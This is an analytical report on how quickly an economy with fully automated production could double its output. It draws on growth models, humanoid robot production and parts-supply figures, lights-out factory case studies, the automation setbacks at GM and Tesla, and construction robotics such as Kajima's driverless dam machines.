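Binder estimates the length of the first doubling with two models. The simpler one adds a fully automated sector to the existing economy. This sector starts from nothing, receives a share s of the existing economy's yearly output Y, and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows according to

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the maximum growth rate. If the existing economy stays the same size, the solution is

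K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y a year. If each dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the sector then needs capital of vY. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + gv/s)/g

Suppose g is 0.6 a year, v is 3 (roughly the ratio in the American economy now) and s is 0.13. Americans invest about 13 percent of GDP in structures, equipment and housing, so investors could divert little more than that. Then gv/s is 13.8, the logarithm of 14.8 is 2.70, and dividing by g gives 4.5 years for the first doubling. If investors divert only 0.1 percent of GDP, it takes 12.5 years. His figures for the two cases are about five and twelve years.

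Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output. Even with investment of 13 percent of GDP, the sector adds only 17 percent to total output after two years and 36 percent after three. The second doubling takes 1.8 years and the third 1.4, close to the 1.2 years a doubling takes at a steady growth rate of 0.6 a year.

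Two of these inputs are doubtful. Diverting 13 percent of GDP would leave nothing to replace worn-out equipment in the rest of the economy, which would start to shrink. If investors could divert only 3 percent, the first doubling would take 6.9 years. But a value of 3 for v is too high for a growth rate of 0.6, because a sector that grows this fast by reinvesting all its output needs only $1.67 of capital (1/0.6) per dollar of output after wear. Correcting both inputs gives a first doubling of 5.9 years.

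### The same change industry by industry

The fuller model uses the American input-output tables, grouped into 71 industries. A computer program searches, as a planner would, for the fastest route from today's economy to the fastest-growing mix of industries. At each moment, it sets how much of each industry's plant to run and what new plant to build. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now, and no industry can produce more than its plant allows.

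The planner's final goal hardly affects what industry should make along the way. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to get onto the highway first, whatever the destination. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in ten years would first expand the industries that make capital goods and switch to shoes near the end.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of both compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer to double, and utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and new power plants need a lot of capital. Because every industry uses energy, utilities serve as the table's proxy for the size of the whole economy.

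| Scenario | Years to 2 times today's utilities output | Years to 4 times | Years to 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers have a cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computers have a cost, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Building the robots and computers adds only about two months to the time industry takes to double for the first time, while running plants day and night nearly halves that time. Power utilities already run most of the time, so most of the gain from running day and night must come from the factories and builders that supply new power plants.

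The 2.4-year figure assumes that new plant starts work at once and that people save as much as the planner wants. If new plant takes six months to start work and saving is capped at 50 percent of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and a 30 percent cap, the first takes 6.7 years. The most plausible combinations give roughly four to five years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. American war planners ran into the same limit when they had money for new plants but too few machine tools to equip them.

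A first doubling in four to five years would be about as fast as the growth of wartime American industry, which had idle plants and unemployed people to draw on. A second doubling in little more than two years would have no precedent in a large country.

The real change could be slower than the one in the model. The program has exact figures for what every industry needs, whereas American officials in 1942 ordered far more than industry could make. The model also lets an industry switch freely between products within the same one of its 71 groups. A tractor maker can therefore switch to machine tools overnight, without the delay car companies had in switching to aircraft.

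In the model, robots and AI also do every job from the first day. But Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, driving up the prices of physical goods. More people might work in factories during the boom, so labor could be scarcer in the first years of an industrial explosion than before it. However, firms would also improve their methods, which the model holds fixed, and the economy might already be making more capital goods by the time AI could do every job.

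### Why converting existing capital saves little time

The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure, some of which could be turned into factories. When the planner in the model could tear down this capital and reuse some of its value, electricity output doubled at most a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large share was reusable.

Most existing capital is already making things people need, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel or turbines. Postponing purchases of cars and appliances would hardly help, because durable goods are less than 2 percent of consumption. These results depend on keeping consumption at today's level. A country at war might accept lower consumption, but the United States got only a small part of its extra war output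 by cutting consumption.

Conversion can help much more with a single product that starts from low output, such as robots. A few car plants have enough floor space to multiply the world's production of humanoids (robots with roughly human bodies) many times over.

### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière, who work at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

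| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Robotic arms do the most factory work of the five and have grown the slowest. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for humanoids unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Quadrupeds have a steadier market in inspection and security, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

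Humanoid production kept growing fast in 2026, although the counts differ. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's total, while the research firm Omdia counted a little over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000.

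Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 from July to September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total would be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to Epoch's trend.

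Few of these robots work in factories. Entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data accounted for over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year, and manufacturing for 13 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Growth in the third quarter came mainly from robots that serve or guide visitors in places such as theme parks and shops, while manufacturers were still mostly running trials. These shipments are good evidence that factories can make more humanoids, but they reveal little about how much work the robots can do.

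### What a sudden rise in demand could do

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than present trends would supply. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand. Their table lists the yearly growth factor before and after each surge, where 2.8 means that production multiplied by 2.8 each year. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

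| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small drones flown by video link, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

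They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times as the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. Quadruped production now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. That speed-up would raise the yearly multiple to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to eight months. Production of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

They suppose that humanoid production slows to doubling every nine months and reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that demand then surges. Three years of faster growth would bring production to between 10 million and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

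A handful of cases can't establish how large the speed-up would be. The drone figure also looks too low, since the same source reports that production went from artisan workshops to over two million drones a year. And there is no obvious reason for a surge to multiply growth by the same factor in young and old industries. Demand for a robot that could replace a worker might be much stronger than demand for tanks, but wartime governments could order car companies to stop making cars.

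### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also estimated that a robot factory in China could open in 6 to 9 months if money were no constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 8 months from the start of construction to trial production. In most Western countries a new factory takes 2 years or more, but a firm can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

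Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate assumes that robot factories will make nearly as many units per square foot as car factories. It is based partly on a factory run by the robot maker Agility, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year but currently makes only 150 to 500. At Agility's output per square foot when it makes 500 a year, 10 million robots a year would need more than a billion square feet.

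Staffing would be a smaller problem. They estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build the 20 plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Even several times that number would be a small share of the world's factory workers, so a general labor shortage would hardly limit robot assembly.

Tesla has converted part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to make humanoid robots. According to the Russian news report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), the company removed two car lines in 46 days and replaced them with most of a line designed to make up to a million Optimus robots a year. Production had started by October 2026, but Tesla still had to get about 10,000 parts working. Elon Musk expected to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and the company had not said how many it had made, according to Tesla Mag's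 *Optimus*. Most of the delay is likely to come from the robot itself, especially its hands, rather than from converting the plant.

The parts most likely to run short are precision reducers, the gears at each joint that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40. In Epoch's reference design, six are planetary reducers and four are cycloidal reducers, both for joints that carry heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the number produced in 2025. The real limit is lower, because other machines need these gears too.

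The supply of strain-wave reducers, the compact gears in wrists and fingers, would limit production to a million humanoids a year. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would each limit it to about 1.25 million, and planetary roller screws, which push or pull a limb in a straight line, to 1.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful.

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* ranks the risks differently. It treats cycloidal gears as easier to scale up, and strain-wave gears and roller screws as the bigger problems. Only a few firms make strain-wave gears, which require special tooling, precise measuring equipment and long qualification tests. The two rankings are compatible, because a part can be scarce now and still be easy to make more of.

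The shortage exists partly because robot makers can't promise suppliers large orders for years ahead, so suppliers don't build dedicated production lines and the parts stay expensive. McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, so even the cheapest set costs as much as the complete robot in Binder's calculations. A surge in demand would give suppliers the orders, but they would still have to build the production lines.

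Reducer production could probably grow quickly. The gears must be precise to micrometers, a much looser tolerance than computer chips require, and making them doesn't take clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge, and think a surge could multiply it by 10 to 30. But if Optimus used as many planetary and cycloidal gears per robot as the reference design, Tesla's target of about a million robots a year would alone require twice the present supply.

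Dexterous hands would add to the demand. Denain and Rivière say Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, while McKinsey says it has 50 in both hands combined and 28 in its body. If most firms chose such hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Many warehouse and light factory jobs need only a simple gripper, so manufacturers could begin with robots for those jobs.

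### How many robots there could be by 2030

Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids, which account for both factories and parts, are lower than past surges alone would suggest. If demand surged at the end of 2027, much of 2028 would go into building factories, leaving about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and 100 to 200 million drones look achievable.

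Market forecasts are much lower. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 500,000 humanoids for 2030, and IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000. Forecasts for growing markets can go out of date quickly. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in 2026, but Chinese firms must have passed that total by September if Counterpoint's count is right. Still, the forecasts are probably lower mainly because market analysts don't assume a sudden jump in what robots can do.

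Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year if plants run day and night. This is compatible with Epoch's figures only near their upper end. If annual humanoid output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 to 7.5 million over three years, manufacturers would have built about 6 million in total. To bring that total to 20 million one year later, they would have to more than triple annual output again. In the model, American factories also build all the robots, while Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids. An expansion that relied on American factories would start from a much smaller base and face longer construction times.

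Epoch's estimate leaves out robots building robots and assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production, by helping to build factories, make parts and collect data for training better robots. Before then there would be too few robots to make much difference. Final assembly needs so few people that the first useful robots would probably raise production more by working at the firms that make gears, screws and sensors, provided those firms had machines standing idle for lack of workers.

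## What factories that run without workers show about speed

Some factories already run for hours or days with nobody on the floor. Journalists call them dark or lights-out factories because machines don't need lighting. They are the closest equivalent so far to the robot-run plants in the growth estimates.

### Seconds per unit, hours per week and time to build

People call a factory fast when it finishes a unit every few seconds, runs for more hours of the week, or can add capacity quickly, but only the last of these is expansion. A line that finishes a phone every six seconds will still work at that rate next year. Running it for more hours raises output once, and after that the owner has to build more capacity to raise it further. Longer hours also raise the growth rate in Binder's model, but they don't shorten the time it takes to build a new plant.

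Reports about Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, often confuse these measures. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* is wrong that the factory runs without people, since visitors have reported people working there. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* corrects the speed to one phone every 3.15 seconds, which is the number of seconds in a year divided by 10 million phones a year. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, gives one phone every six seconds, or 600 an hour.

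The last two figures are compatible if 600 phones an hour is the speed of a single line, as Schmidt reported in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*. One line running without a break would make 5.3 million phones a year. The factory has 11 lines, according to Shi (2024) in *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*. At that speed, all 11 together would need only about 29 hours a week to make 10 million phones a year. So either some lines are much slower or the lines stand idle for most of the week. Neither figure shows how long Xiaomi would need to build a second factory.

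The same confusion is possible at a new air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou owned by the Chinese company TCL. An unmanned line there finishes a unit every seven seconds, according to Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). TCL designed the plant to make eight million units a year but expects to make about four million in 2026, perhaps because the plant is still starting up or lacks orders.

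### Who still works at FANUC, Amberg and Drachten

The Japanese robot maker FANUC has the best-known lights-out factories and was already using the method in 2001. By one estimate in Machine Design's *Barely There*, its robots build 50 robots a day and can run untended for up to 30 days. Fifty a day is about 1,500 a month, but FANUC was making around 8,000 a month by the time it completed its 750,000th robot, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The estimate must therefore describe either a small part of FANUC's production or an earlier stage of it.

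In its *Introduction of Factories*, FANUC claims that it machines parts unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots also assemble and test servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors. Larger products still need workers, who assemble machine-tool spindles alongside robots and work with them on the heavy parts of other machines. FANUC says the robots it makes are transported and tested automatically, but doesn't claim that they are assembled automatically.

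One small stoppage can end a long unmanned run because nobody is there to clear it. FANUC's machining plant near Mount Tsukuba has 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. The robots use cameras to find each part before loading it into a machine. If a camera misses a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, visual inspection and screw inspection are still hard to automate.

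At Siemens's industrial controller plant in Amberg, Germany, machines do about 75 percent of the work, according to *Amberg Electronics Plant is perfect example of automated production*, a Siemens text reposted by rosettanet. The plant makes 17 million components a year and switches between products 350 times a day, according to Smart Industry's *A factory of the future...in Amberg*. An earlier report in Drives & Controls gave about 15 million products a year. If the two counts are comparable, output grew by only 13 percent between them, though Siemens may not have wanted more. The company's two factories in Amberg employ around 4,500 people, according to Evertiq (2026). That total probably includes many engineers and office staff.

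Philips makes electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands. Markoff (2012), in *Skilled work, without the worker*, described 128 robot arms there doing work that hundreds of people did by hand at a sister factory in China. The arms moved so fast that Philips put them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them.

Drachten still needed far more people than those supervisors. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that the site had 1,500 employees and made close to eight million shavers a year, although it also houses a research center. DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024) reports that the site employed 1,700 people by 2024, and that Philips planned to cut 400 jobs by moving baby bottles and some other products to Indonesia and to an outside supplier. Philips had run a robot line there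 for more than a decade, but apparently still found it cheaper to move those products than to automate them.

### Phones, appliances and machine tools in China

Schmidt visited Xiaomi at its invitation and collected company figures comparing the Changping line with a conventional one. The conventional line was 600 meters long and needed 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour. The Changping line is 310 meters long and makes 600 an hour with 220 employees, or about four times as many phones per worker and per meter.

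Xiaomi says its smartphone assembly line is 81 percent automated. The workers who remain clean camera lenses under a microscope, inspect phones and step in when something goes wrong. They also load the machines that place components and move finished phones to packaging, according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026).

The shorter assembly line could matter more for expansion than the smaller staff, because a compact plant takes less construction. But an assembly plant is only a small part of what it takes to make phones. Xiaomi spent 2.4 billion yuan on the factory, about 4 percent of the roughly 60 billion yuan worth of phones it expected the factory to produce each year. Most of a phone's value is in chips, screens and other parts that suppliers make in their own factories, so Xiaomi could not keep doubling its output unless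 those suppliers expanded too.

Other Chinese factories have cut their staff without removing everyone. Gree, a competitor of TCL, now needs 20 people instead of more than 70 on a 480-meter line for outdoor air-conditioner units, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

Shenyang Machine Tool is more relevant to an industrial explosion because it makes equipment for other factories. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, 武 and 洪 (2026) found more than ten large machining centers running there late at night with almost nobody around. A worker used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand. A manager said the automated line had raised efficiency by 50 percent, and the company has converted three workshops so far. A Japanese plant that makes machining centers can run unattended for up to 72 hours and came with a 30 percent increase in capacity, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory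 with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019).

A dark factory may also have moved its workers instead of replacing them. 武 and 洪 report that at an Ansteel group iron-ore plant, robots inspect and clean around the grinding mills while staff run the process from a control center two kilometers away.

Removing the last workers tends to cost the most. The trade magazine Assembly quotes an industry source who says that few factories assembling products such as cars or appliances run without workers, because eliminating the last 30 percent of operators is expensive. Some of those that do run this way only on the night shift, which people find hardest. Cheap general-purpose robots could lower the expense, since the owner wouldn't need a special machine for each remaining job.

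### How long automated plants take to build

Highly automated plants vary in how long they take to build. The table compares four of them, but only roughly, because two of the times are measured from an announcement and two from the start of construction.

| Plant | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi air conditioners, Wuhan | Construction began November 2024 | First production October 2025 | 11 months |
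| FANUC robots, Tsukuba | Plan announced April 2017 | First production due August 2018 | 16 months |
| Xiaomi phones, Changping | Construction began July 2021 | First production February 2024 | 31 months |
| Siemens electronics, Amberg | Plan announced March 2026 | Completion due 2030 | About 4 years |

Peng reports in *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build* that builders finished the factory's frame in two months and began installing equipment after six. Xiaomi claims this was almost twice as fast as the industry average, but it planned to start large-scale production only the following year.

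Changping took much longer, although the approvals took only 84 days, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi’s Phase 2 Smart Factory Expected to Produce 10 Million High-End Mobile*. Builders started in July 2021 (TechNode, 2022) and finished the main structure in February 2023. Mass production began in July 2024, and Xiaomi planned to have every line running by the end of that year, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi’s Smart Factory in Changping, Beijing Is Completed and Operational*. Pandemic restrictions in 2022 may have caused some of the delay.

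Siemens has used a detailed computer simulation to plan its new factory in Amberg, which will have driverless transport and humanoid robots. ABI Research's *Siemens Announces High-Tech Electronics Factory in Germany* gives 2030 as the completion date. Siemens may be spreading out its spending, so the plan doesn't show how fast the company could build the factory if it hurried.

FANUC's expansion is especially informative because its robots help to make more robots. The company planned to raise its capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month, according to FANUC's announcement of its 500,000th robot (2017). If all the extra capacity had arrived 16 months after the announcement, FANUC's capacity would have been on pace to double in about a year and a half. But the new plant was to start with 2,000 robots a month and build up to 4,000 later, according to FANUC's construction plan (2017). If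 only the first 2,000 had been added in those 16 months, doubling at that rate would have taken more than three years.

FANUC didn't keep growing at either pace. When it completed its 750,000th robot, its capacity was still 11,000 robots a month, and it was using only about three-quarters of that. Its robots could help make more robots, but it probably didn't have enough customers to justify another plant.

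The time FANUC takes to add capacity also varies widely by project. In May 2018, FANUC's *Factory Expansion and New Factory Construction* announced two extensions to existing machine factories, due in September and November, that would each raise capacity by half. But FANUC announced a new plant for machining motor parts in *Construction of New Factory* (2019) and apparently didn't move production into it until June 2024, the date given in its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Project size, demand and the pandemic probably explain more of the difference than the degree of automation.

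Even a fully automated factory grows by adding buildings and machines. A FANUC factory has cut, bent, welded and painted the company's robot-controller cabinets automatically since 2000. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company expanded the factory's capacity by adding a second and a third building.

### Chip plants with few operators

Chip plants, or fabs, are the strongest test of whether removing operators speeds up expansion. They were among the first factories to automate the movement of their product almost completely. Around 2000, the industry adopted 300-millimeter wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on), and a full box of them was too heavy for people to carry all day. Vehicles on overhead rails now carry sealed boxes between machines, and software routes each box. People mainly maintain the machines and adjust the process.

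Fabs still take years to build. TSMC began building its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, in April 2022. Builders worked day and night, and the fab opened in February 2024. Volume production began that December, 32 months after construction started. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024.

Removing operators from chip factories, or fabs, didn't end the delay in building new ones, because operators hadn't caused it. A company still has to build an extremely clean factory, wait for hundreds of complex machines, connect them to gas, water and power, and adjust them until enough of the chips work. Fabs have also become larger and more complicated since 2000, which could hide some of the time that automation saved. But if automatic operation made a plant much easier to copy, there should be some sign of it in fabs by now.

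People still built the fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona, installed the equipment and made the chipmaking machines, as they presumably did for all the factories in the table. These plants are good evidence that machines can replace most operators and run for more hours, but we can't infer from them how fast robots could build another plant, because nobody has yet tried building one that way.

### What went wrong at General Motors and Tesla

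Automation can also delay new capacity. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s under its chairman, Roger Smith. It formed a robot company with FANUC in 1982, and in 1985 it opened a car plant on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck. The plant had about 260 robots for jobs such as welding and painting, and driverless carts to deliver parts.

Some painting robots sprayed one another instead of the cars, and GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. Carts and other equipment also broke down. A year after opening, the plant made only about half as many cars an hour as planned. GM eventually simplified some of the automation and gave jobs back to people, who could see when a car was out of place and correct for it.

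During the same years, GM and Toyota reopened an old GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture. They hired many of its former workers and used Toyota's methods with relatively little new automation. The factory soon needed fewer hours of work per car than GM's more automated plants, and its cars had fewer defects.

Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and repeated part of GM's mistake with its Model 3. Elon Musk had planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla made only 2,425 in the fourth quarter of that year. At its battery plant in Nevada, the automated lines that assembled battery modules did not work properly. Tesla had to rewrite much of their software and have workers do some of the assembly in the meantime.

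In Fremont, a complicated network of conveyor belts was supposed to carry parts to the assembly line, but it worked so badly that Tesla removed it. One robot often failed to pick up the soft fiberglass mats it was supposed to place on battery packs. Engineers then found that the cars didn't need the mats. In April 2018 Musk said that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated".

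That June, Tesla took about three weeks to set up another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. The line relied much more on people and used some spare equipment. Tesla passed 5,000 cars a week at the end of the month, and about a fifth of them came from the tent. People made this expansion faster because they could start work without custom machinery or months of programming.

### Whether better AI would remove the cause

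Robots at GM and Tesla mostly repeated programmed movements. This worked well when each part arrived in the same place with the same shape. A soft mat, or a car body slightly out of position, could stop them.

Small failures add up quickly on a long production line. Suppose 100 stations stand in a row with no space to store parts between them, and each works 99 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all 100 work at once only 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the time. If each station works 99.9 percent of the time, the figure rises to 90 percent. Real lines keep some parts between stations to reduce this effect. Workers also reduce it, because they can straighten a part or clear a jam in seconds.

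AI that could see an unfamiliar problem and correct it would remove much of this weakness. Factories already handle some variation. FANUC's robots pick jumbled parts out of bins, and Xiaomi can convert a line to a new phone in ten hours instead of a week. But Philips's shaver lines, which the company designed for speed, can't vary the order of the steps or handle more than minor differences between parts, according to EFFRA's *Handling capabilities as enabler of mass customization in the consumer goods sector*.

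Better AI would also help a company find design mistakes before building anything. It might have checked whether the battery needed a mat. But robots also need hands that can grip soft or tiny parts, and sensors that survive years of use. Some faults would still appear only when the real machines ran together. Engineers would then have to replace parts and test the line again, even if AI diagnosed each fault immediately. Repairing a line once it is in operation requires many of the same abilities as installing it.

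If general-purpose robots became as adaptable as people, a company could perhaps staff a new line as quickly as Tesla staffed its tent. That would speed up expansion by avoiding the custom automation that delayed the Model 3. However, the tent was only for final assembly, and it received painted car bodies from the existing factory and batteries from Nevada. To double the whole operation, Tesla would also have needed more presses, paint shops and battery lines, and other companies would have had to make that equipment first.

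## What robots can do in construction, installation and maintenance

A factory that runs without operators still has to be built, and its machines have to be installed and repaired. The estimates of very fast growth assume that robots do this work too. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, construction's share of output is about four times what it is now, so there would also be much more of this work to do. If robots couldn't do it, the number of builders and technicians would limit growth.

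The number of builders and installers limits how much capacity a country can add in a year, while the number of repairers limits how much it can keep running, because repair work grows with the total already built. If robots needed an hour of human repair for every 100 hours they worked, a technician working 2,000 hours a year could look after about 23 robots running day and night. At that rate, 20 million robots would need almost 900,000 technicians, and that number would double each time the number of robots doubled.

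Building and maintaining a plant takes roughly six kinds of work: leveling the ground, putting up the structure, running pipes and cables, setting and aligning the machines, commissioning the plant, and repairing whatever breaks. As of late 2026, robots replace a lot of labor in some earthworks and in a few repetitive building jobs, but they do very little of the rest.

### Driverless machines at a Japanese dam

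The construction company Kajima has used driverless machines at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan since 2019. The dam consists mostly of cemented sand and gravel, which bulldozers spread and rollers compact in layers. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, describes how the companies fitted ordinary machines with satellite positioning, laser scanners and computers. Software plans the day's work, assigns each machine an area and a route, and corrects the plan when conditions change.

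Asai (2023) reported after an industry visit that the driverless machines on the dam covered up to 97 percent of a layer's area and once ran for 28 hours and 20 minutes without a break. In May 2023 the builders placed 281,000 cubic meters of material. Asai worked for Maeda, one of Kajima's partners on the project, so these aren't independent measurements.

Visitors to Japan's Naruse Dam were told that three controllers, 400 kilometers away, ran 14 driverless machines day and night, and that the project had broken the country's 1960 record for the most material placed in a month, according to Iwate Prefecture's *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ 2025年７月号* (2025). So driverless machines can build a dam at least as fast as Japanese crews ever have, but it's unclear how much of the speed came from automation, because Naruse is also a very large dam and its material is easy to spread.

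The machines also placed material much more slowly than the site could supply it. The three mixing lines could each make 360 cubic meters an hour, and together they could have made all the sand-and-gravel mix placed in May 2023 in about ten days. Weather, inspections or work at the edges of each layer may have taken up much of the month.

People still drove excavators along the edges, where concrete forms got in the way, and worked in places with poor satellite reception. On the day of Asai's visit, they also drove the dump trucks because of where the work was. The team adjusted the machines' paths every day by trial and error.

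Kajima later also automated the trucks. In *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an application for an industry award, the company reports that one person controlled up to seven trucks, replacing a method that needed 11 people. It ran the system for a total of three and a half months. Some of the reduction in workers was due to conveyors that Kajima had installed to carry the material about 800 meters to the dam. In the older method, the trucks drove all the way to the mixing plant.

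Taisei, a second contractor at Naruse, had more trouble. *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook from Japan's land ministry, reports that Taisei ran a single driverless truck there, that a person had to load it, and that its radio link sometimes cut out. At the Omoigawa project, Taisei's machines could drive themselves, but faults and communication problems made them inefficient. A 2026 award application published by JCMA, Japan's construction machinery association, claims that Taisei's control system has since made loading, hauling and spreading fully unmanned on a real job.

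Autonomous excavators have also worked on sites other than dams. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2021 that theirs loaded material about as fast as an experienced operator and could run for more than 24 hours without help. American firms such as Built Robotics and Bedrock Robotics fit similar controls to ordinary machines. Digging and loading loose material suits robots because a slightly misplaced scoop does no harm, whereas the same error in a trench next to a buried gas pipe could damage the pipe.

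### Solar panels, concrete and drywall

Maximo, a subsidiary of the American power company AES, makes a robot that picks up solar panels and places them on their supports. Four of these robots installed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield in California. Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation* reports that each robot placed more than one panel a minute, and that crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. These figures, which come from AES, imply that two or three people worked with each robot.

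A Maximo manager told PV Tech to expect 400 to 500 panels per shift, which fits a rate of about one a minute for eight hours. If a panel produces 600 watts, a robot that places 450 per shift and works 250 shifts a year would install about 68 megawatts a year. AES hoped to use the robots on up to 5,000 megawatts over three years. That would take about 25 robots, so making enough of them wouldn't be a problem for this task.

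According to AES's *Maximo*, the robot does only the mechanical installation of the panels. Other crews drive the posts into the ground, mount the supports and connect the cables. If placing panels takes a fifth of the labor on a solar farm, doubling the output of those workers would cut total labor by only 10 percent. Maximo was also building only about 15 percent of the Bellefield project's second phase, according to Oitzman of The Robot Report.

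Among AES's competitors, Terabase Energy assembles panels and supports in a temporary factory at the site, and the Chinese company Leapting sells a robot that places panels. Both systems still rely on crews for much of the work.

Robots for buildings also tend to do one step while people do the steps around it:

- **Layout:** robots from Dusty Robotics and HP print the positions of walls and pipes on concrete floors. HP claims up to ten times the productivity of workers with tape and chalk.
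- **Rebar tying:** TyBot, made by Advanced Construction Robotics, ties the crossing steel bars in bridge decks. The company claims more than 1,000 ties an hour with one supervisor, but workers lay the bars first.
- **Drywall:** a robot from Canvas sprays and sands the joints between wall panels. The company claims this takes about two days instead of five to seven. Workers still hang the panels.

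These are manufacturers' claims, probably based on jobs that suit their machines. The table gives more detailed figures from sites where robots did part of the work.

| Task and site | Result compared with the usual method | People still needed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing solar panels, Bellefield | Nearly twice as many per person-hour | Two or three per robot | AES |
| Hauling material, Naruse | 1 person instead of 11, with help from conveyors | One controller for up to seven trucks | Kajima |
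| Moving forms on the dam's stepped faces, Naruse | Five times as efficient | Two-fifths of the usual crew | Japanese land ministry |
| Moving forms on sloping concrete, Naruse | Three times as efficient | One-fifth of the usual crew | Japanese land ministry |
| Placing concrete by tower crane, Naruse | 5 percent faster | One operator to watch | Kajima |
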